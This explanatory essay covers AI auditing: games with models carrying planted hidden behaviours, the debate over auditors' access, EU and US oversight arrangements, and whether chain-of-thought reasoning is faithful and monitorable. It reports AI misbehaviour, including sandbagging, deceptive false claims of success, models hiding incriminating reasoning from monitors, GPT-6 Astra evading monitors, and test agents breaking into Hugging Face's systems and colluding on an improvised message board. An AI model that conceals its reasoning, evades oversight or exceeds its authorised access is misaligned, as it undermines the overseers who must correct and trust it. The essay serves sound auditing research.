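The first agent investigates a model by talking to it, searching its training data and reading its features. It solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early idea and stuck with it, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. More attempts alone should account for some of this improvement. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, will include at least one success about 75% of the time, but a real auditor isn't told which of ten different answers is right.

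Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to the agent's successes. It warns that these results may be unrepresentative because it had used this game while developing the agent. It also warns that the agent struggles with some things people find easy, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so the tools that help the agent most may not be the ones that help human auditors most.

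The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has described. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but auditing is much easier when someone already knows what to look for.

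Anthropic also used these agents on its own models. During the 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4, the third agent noticed that the model's conversations tended to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Nobody can calculate a success rate for an audit like this, because there is no list of everything that was wrong with Opus 4. Nobody can calculate one for the internal inspections in Anthropic's 2026 system cards either, because it isn't known in how many transcripts the investigators missed signs that the model had recognised a test.

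### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues created a much larger set of games, called AuditBench. It has 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is so protective of animals that it withholds information from users who might harm them.

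Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the confessions, had another model remove the revealing parts, and trained each model on the edited answers. A second, harsher version of this training also penalised the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions give the 56 models.

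An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then audited each of them. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it had to submit ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

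| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs the internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a second model writing varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a second model writing varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without the second model | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
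| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester with standard scenarios | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Tools that use the model's internals helped with some models, mainly those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time on average with an internal tool and 40.2% without one. On the models with the harsher training, internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

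A good black-box tool can reveal something that the internal ones miss. With the model that flatters Anthropic's staff, the agent rarely noticed anything odd in ordinary chat, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. That led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and it identified the flattery in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

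Features were useful in another case, a model that criticises specific laws on AI. With ordinary chat, the agent recognised this behaviour in only one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and for criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 with the best black-box tools, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a model that describes another model's internal activity in words.

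### Why the internal tools did badly

These results seriously challenge the assumption that looking inside a model is always the best way to audit it. They do less to weaken the case for access itself, because some of the failures came from how the agent used its tools. For a model that cheats at programming by fitting its answers to the known tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was an excellent clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

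A stronger agent or an experienced researcher might have used the same evidence better. Someone with white-box access can also use every black-box tool, so the extra access can hurt a careful auditor only by distracting her. In AuditBench, the agent also could not search the training data, which was one of the two methods Anthropic found most useful in the earlier game.

The success rates also depended heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the harsher training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group most resembles future models with real hidden faults. They also suspect planted behaviours may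 be easier to find than natural ones, because such narrow training changes a small and readable part of the network.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer service agent has a hidden fault, and that her audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of such faults and she finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the chance falls only to 8%. The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the auditing agent would report a fault in a harmless model. If an auditor submits ten suspicions about a model with one fault, at least nine are wrong.

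In a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors with black-box access also failed to identify models that were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did worse than they could on tests of their abilities. This makes sense, since a model that hides an ability gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

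The best-known argument for giving auditors more access came before these experiments. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out that calls for audits often don't specify what auditors should be able to see. They distinguish several kinds of access, and the right-hand column of the table shows how each would apply to the triage assistant.

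| Access | What the auditor can do | Auditing the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and observe outputs | She submits invented patients and records their categories |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | She sees that the assistant nearly chose a different category |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the system, but not copy its weights | She reads features through a connection that the company controls |
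| White-box | Inspect, alter and copy the whole model | She retrains a copy to see what it is capable of |
| Outside-the-box | See code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests | She finds that the records contain few dialysis patients |

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Since nobody can try every input, auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape their conclusions. An auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. If the triage assistant refuses to give dangerous advice, for example, she can't tell whether the model itself is cautious or a filter is blocking its answers. The difference matters for repairs. It also matters for safety, because a user who gets around the filter would be using a model nobody has tested. A developer who knows the tests can also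 train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault.

White-box access lets auditors use more powerful methods. They can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, which lets them search for failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also train the model a little further, or fine-tune it, to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Fine-tuning might be especially useful against sandbagging, because it may bring out an ability that the model is hiding. AuditBench tested neither method, so the poor results of its internal tools don't weaken this part of the case for white-box access.

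Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries handle the problem with legal agreements, and that auditors could work on the company's premises or through a connection that lets them analyse the weights without copying them. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, since "we found no hidden objective" means much less if the auditors could only chat with the model. (Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which audits models for a living and benefits from better access. That is a reason to check their arguments, but the arguments don't depend on it.)

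### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that this access has its own advantages for proving what a system did. If an auditor submits a patient's record and the triage assistant puts a dying man in the least urgent category, the company can't dispute that the assistant did it. Evidence from inside the model or from documents is less conclusive, because the company can always dispute what a feature means or how much a memo influenced the product.

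Black-box tests also reveal fewer trade secrets and cost less. The same test works on systems with completely different designs. An auditor can run it before release, repeat it after every update, and use it to test situations that haven't happened yet.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption, much like a legal one, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose a law allows the customer service agent to make serious mistakes in at most 1% of requests, and an auditor tests it on 1,000. An agent exactly at the limit would make ten mistakes on average. If the law presumes that the agent complies, the auditor can reject that presumption only after about 16 mistakes, because an agent at the limit would make at least that many only 5% of the time. If the company has to prove that the agent complies, the agent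 can make no more than about four. Between five and 15 mistakes, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't show an auditor what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. These tests may also fail to provide what a person needs to sue a company, and in such cases the auditor needs more access. But they think full access to the process of building a model is often unnecessary, partly because nobody can tailor an audit to every feature of every system.

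They agree with Casper and colleagues much more than the titles of the two papers suggest. Both groups want to keep black-box tests but think black-box access isn't always enough. They differ mainly in the kind of fault they have in mind. If the auditor can define the fault in advance, such as exceeding a limit on serious mistakes, black-box tests will usually be enough to check for it. With a hidden objective, she doesn't know what to count until she has a hypothesis about what the objective might be. Features and training data can help her form one, although AuditBench shows that well-designed prompts may help more. She can then confirm the hypothesis with black-box tests that the company can't easily dispute. Those tests still have to resemble real use, since two policies that behave identically in every test can differ elsewhere.

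### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

Until recently, outside auditors of commercial models had only the access that companies chose to give them. Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that voluntary audits of the leading models had used black-box access and limited documentation. Governments also depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting far enough to discuss possible access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked.

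A company can also let a government test its model but leave something important out of the testing. The British AI Security Institute found a universal way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had said that independent assessments help to validate safety claims.

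On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office normally starts by asking for documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 covers these requests, and that the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. Article 92 lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so it can go beyond black-box tests.

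The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq). In one set, it asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

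Document requests help against secrecy, because a company that supplies misleading answers risks a fine. They help much less in finding a hidden objective, because a company can't disclose a fault it hasn't discovered. To find one, the Commission would have to evaluate the model or rely on outside experts. A voluntary code of practice under the Act asks companies with the most capable models to send the AI Office a safety report on each model and, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that such experts need expanded access, and compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison is a little unfair, because black-box tools did well in AuditBench.

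### The White House accord and Anthropic's evaluators

The United States has relied on promises from AI companies. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could therefore keep the second pledge by hiring an auditor who examines its procedures and never looks inside a model.

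Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the company hires her and "third-party" if it doesn't. The AI Office is a third party by this definition. The auditors in the accord are closer to external auditors, who have a reason to stay on good terms with their clients.

Anthropic went further and promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Its first choice was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

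In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

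This arrangement is much stronger than anything in the accord, but METR is the only evaluator that has it. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in that tier. Early in October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies worry about trade secrets, but to judge the risk, an auditor may need the facts that a company most wants to keep secret, such as how it trains its models.

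### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task: versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documents and conversations with staff. The list covers most of what Casper and colleagues ask for, although no assessor gets everything on it.

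Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the work four organisations will do at OpenAI. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it if they did. This is very close to an audit for a hidden objective. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals during training, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

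| Arrangement | What the company discloses | To whom | Are internals included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents that show compliance, and the model if the Commission evaluates it | The Commission's AI Office | They can be, including source code |
| White House accord | Evidence about its safety practices | An outside auditor or evaluator | The company and the auditor decide |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what its own risk teams see | METR, which publishes its findings | Internal systems, but not the model architecture |
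| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, saved versions, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, which will publish two reports | Saved versions and tools for independent tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Outputs of saved versions and records from one training run | METR | METR can sample from the saved versions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Transluce, which can't publish results on internal-only models | Access to selected models |
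| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal activity during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published | Yes |

Critics said these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without the company's prior approval. Zvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to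 more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR had proposed such a standard in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes its view that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.)

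The rules on publication may matter as much as the access. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that the report was missing something, but not that training had rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes.

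## Written reasoning as partial transparency

A language model's written reasoning is easier to share with outsiders than its internals, and people can usually read it without interpretability tools. Brophy (2025) argues in *Black Box Deployed* that this kind of text offers the right amount of transparency to demand from a language model that makes moral decisions.

### Brophy's ten criteria

Brophy calls the demand for full transparency a "category error". He thinks people want to see into an agent's mind so they can judge its intentions and hold it responsible. A language model has no human mind to see into, and its decisions depend on billions of parameters in which nobody can locate coherent reasons. He assumes it has no real moral understanding, and would instead judge it by whether its observable behaviour reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do.

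His ten criteria replace older ones, such as predictability and explainability, which he thinks suit only rule-based programs.

| Criterion | What Brophy asks of the system |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Its behaviour stays within the range of ethically defensible human responses |
| Context sensitivity | It adjusts to social, cultural and situational details |
| Normative integrity | It keeps to a defined set of values and resists biases in its training data |
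| Metaethical awareness | It acknowledges reasonable moral disagreement and the limits of its knowledge |
| Systemic resilience | It keeps behaving well under attack or stress |
| Trustworthiness | Its performance on the other criteria justifies relying on it |
| Corrigibility | People can correct or retrain it effectively |
| Partial transparency | It gives useful insight into its decisions, for instance through its chain of thought |
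| Functional autonomy | It handles complex moral tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | It finds sound responses to new dilemmas and can criticise flawed norms |

Brophy admits that many of these are hard to measure, and describes them as partly aspirational.

His charge of a category error is a valid objection to asking about a machine's intentions, but not to asking what caused its output. The daughter who asks which blood test lowered her father's score, for example, isn't assuming that the machine has a mind.

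Brophy's most original idea is the "sound confabulation". This is an explanation, written after a model has decided, that may not describe the process behind the decision but is still a coherent and ethically well-reasoned justification for it. In his example, a language model controls a driverless public bus whose brakes fail. The bus can swerve left into five jaywalking students or right into a woman with an infant. The model might later report that it counted five people on one side and two on the other, and prioritised minimising casualties. Brophy would accept this report even if the choice came from statistical associations and involved no such calculation.

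Brophy defends this by comparing the bus with people. Research by Jonathan Haidt, Joshua Greene and others suggests that people often reach a moral judgement emotionally and construct their reasons afterwards. Brophy concludes that a machine that constructs its reasons after reaching a judgement is doing functionally much the same thing as people.

He also expects partial transparency to help developers find "moral bugs" and regulators audit a system's behaviour. That doesn't follow if the explanation is a confabulation, because it may not describe what caused the decision and could lead developers to fix the wrong thing.

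### A sound reason before a bad decision

People use explanations both to justify a decision and to predict the next one. A transport authority can judge the bus's report as a justification by checking whether its claims are true and support the choice. The report would be just as good a justification if the company's lawyer had written it. But it is reliable evidence of what the bus will do tomorrow only if it reflects what causes the bus's decisions.

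Suppose the bus also watches its passengers for violence, another job Brophy gives it. A large teenager shoves a smaller one three times, and the bus stops and calls the police. It explains that one boy was much larger, that the shoving was repeated, and that the smaller boy was trying to get away. All of this is true and an excellent reason to call for help. But the larger boy had his hood up, and the bus's model mainly responds to hoods because most of the fights in its training footage involved people with their hoods up.

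The next afternoon, a boy in a school blazer shoves a smaller boy in the same way. Anyone who had read the first explanation would expect the bus to call the police, but it drives on, and the smaller boy gets hurt. The bus explains that rough play is common among schoolchildren and that a police call could do a child lasting harm. An inspector could find the fault by comparing the two incidents, or by showing the bus the first recording with the hood edited out, but she might miss it if she read each report on its own.

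In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The principle is respectable, but it did not predict what either model did after the swap.

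The comparison with human confabulation doesn't solve this problem. If a nurse's stated reasons often differ from her real ones, they are poor evidence about her next decision too, and her hospital should check what she does. Brophy could fairly reply that moral concordance already covers behaviour, but then the evidence comes from behavioural tests, and a confabulation adds little to it. He would accept a machine that resembles an actor playing a virtuous person, provided the actor *reliably* does what a virtuous person would do. Good answers in tests may not show this reliability because of the facsimile problem.

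### Whether models mention what influenced them

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can't read that computation directly, so they often add a cue that could influence the answer and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues they added to questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion, systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

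In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length in writing before they answer, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long reasoning is not necessarily complete. When reinforcement learning made a model use the hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

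Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. (The table leaves out a sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely worked.)

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
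|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size was only weakly related to score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's study, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. A different classifier put the average for the same cases at 82.6%. The percentages therefore seem to depend partly on the hints and the classifier, but both studies found that reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer.

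The explanation a model gives its user can leave out even more than its written reasoning does. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This is a serious problem for Brophy's proposal if the bus's passengers see only the final explanation.

Hint tests have weaknesses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer, even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so one changed answer after a hint is added doesn't prove that the hint caused the change.

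### Explanations as predictions

Mayne and colleagues used a test that doesn't need planted hints. They gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed in age. Five other models then tried to predict each model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, both with and without its explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the benefit of the explanations is:

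gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove. If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. In the experiment, gains ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, so the explanations contained useful information. But 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases.

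Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The predictors' gain fell slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained, so most of it came from plausible reasons that an outsider could have written.

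This result partly supports Brophy, because even a confabulation can help people predict a model that usually decides for ordinary reasons. A confabulation would help much less in the bus case, where the model responds to something an outsider probably wouldn't guess.

### Reasoning that a monitor can use

Written reasoning can be useful for safety without being completely faithful. It is *monitorable* if a monitor, usually a second model, can use it to accurately predict some property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that misbehaving models often write phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor can act on such a phrase even if the rest of the text omits much of what influenced the model.

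Conversely, a monitor can fail even when it has the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models grade another model's analyses of security flaws. The jury saw the code, the other model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. Its grades matched those of human reviewers in 42% of cases. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have matched them in 53%. An independent expert who saw the same material agreed with the human reviewers much more often than the jury did.

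Their other experiment tested whether a monitor could detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. It could, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning had helped it.

### Why hard tasks can force a model to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful. The model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, or the task may be too hard to complete without writing it out. The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on a habit that training could change.

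It comes from the design of the transformer, the network used in nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed series of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only through a token that the model writes. Any long calculation in which each step depends on the last must therefore pass through the text, just as someone who can do only one multiplication in her head must write down intermediate results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work by Emmons and colleagues in which sufficiently difficult tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning.

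Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. The model has to write out some of the reasoning it needs, but not necessarily the incriminating part, and people may not be able to understand the text. Some dangerous actions also require very little reasoning.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a failure of this kind in medical diagnosis. They selected cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, and compared how often it was right with and without a particular fact about the patient. If a model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, then at least (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50, or 20%, of its correct answers depend on that fact. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct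 answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

A model might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values, for example, but then take account of the patient's sex in a single unwritten step. Bürger and colleagues therefore expect reasoning to become monitorable only when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. They tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, so the size of the effect may differ in leading commercial models.

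If they are right, written reasoning protects better against elaborate plans than against simple prejudices. An agent planning a long cyberattack probably has to write down intermediate results, but the bus can respond to a hood without writing anything.

### How training can hide the evidence

When training rewards only the final result, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, so its reasoning may contain plans that would lose it points in an answer. This changes if developers start to reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

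Suppose the customer service agent earns 7 points in training when it solves a problem honestly. If it falsely claims to have fixed the problem, an inattentive grader gives it 10. The developers read the agent's reasoning, find that it plans to make false claims, and subtract 5 points whenever such a plan appears there.

| What the agent does | Points before the penalty | Points after the penalty |
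|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 7 | 7 |
| Makes a false claim and writes the plan in its reasoning | 10 | 5 |
| Makes a false claim without writing the plan | 10 | 10 |

Once developers penalise written plans to deceive, a model earns more reward for honesty than for a false claim with a written plan, but it still earns the most for a false claim without one. The developers may see the suspicious text disappear and conclude that they have fixed the fault. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues on the danger that such penalties push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

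Developers can avoid putting direct pressure on a model's reasoning by hiding it from graders, whether people or programs, so that the reward depends only on the answer or the result. Some indirect pressure remains because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give attractive answers may also change how it reasons. Korbak and colleagues add that developers who repeatedly use the reasoning to find and close loopholes in training may select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

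Hiding the written reasoning from graders also has drawbacks. The reward does nothing to keep the reasoning in readable English, and developers lose a chance to train the model to reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues think a large improvement in behaviour could sometimes justify a small loss of monitorability.

Brophy hopes that visible reasoning will earn public trust, but Korbak and colleagues warn that if users can read the reasoning, the company may come under pressure to train it to "look safe". Training the reasoning to serve as a justification may make it less useful for predicting what the model will do. A company could reduce this conflict by training a separate explanation for the public and keeping the original reasoning untrained for its monitors, although the two would then often differ.

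### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, and that reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, and considers it better aligned than Sol overall. Astra could be both better aligned and less monitorable, but the loss of monitorability makes its alignment harder to check. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

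Davies and Bearman report that Astra can also do many more tasks without any written reasoning, which weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. This may be partly due to its architecture. Press reports said Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can do more reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

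### What the text adds to a test

Written reasoning can provide evidence that output tests cannot. The assessor in the earlier example was left with a 5.9% chance that an agent behaved well only in tests, and more tests of the same kind could not reduce it. Such an agent's reasoning might differ from a good agent's. Suppose that reading the transcripts would expose such an agent 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If she reads them and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If reading would expose such an agent only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 5.3%.

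Suspicious reasoning is therefore more informative than its absence. If the bus's reasoning mentions hoods, its developers know which footage to examine and can test the suspicion by editing a recording. But if the reasoning never mentions hoods, they still have to test whether hoods influence the bus. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident used the agents' reasoning as evidence.

Davies and Bearman recommend testing whether the text is still useful by comparing monitors that see only a model's actions with monitors that also see its reasoning. Suppose the first kind catches 60 of the bus's 100 bad decisions and the second catches 85. If the second figure falls to 62 with a new version of the model, the reasoning now adds almost nothing to monitoring, even if it is as clear and well argued as before. The bus company should then stop relying on the reasoning in its safety case.

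Davies and Bearman want developers to publish this difference for each major model, along with measures of how readable and faithful its reasoning is and of the amount of misbehaviour that monitors miss. They also want qualified outsiders to see the original reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some, but not all, of this information. They also measure monitorability so differently that outsiders can't easily compare their models.

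## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: finding and repairing failures in opaque agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested entered computer systems without authorization, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Nobody could trace in detail how the agents' neural networks had produced this behaviour. Investigators relied on logs, messages and the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI had to decide from that evidence what to repair.

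### From the attack to the attribution

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July, they found that the agents held Hugging Face login credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the intrusion. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved.

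In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) showed the scale of the incident. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

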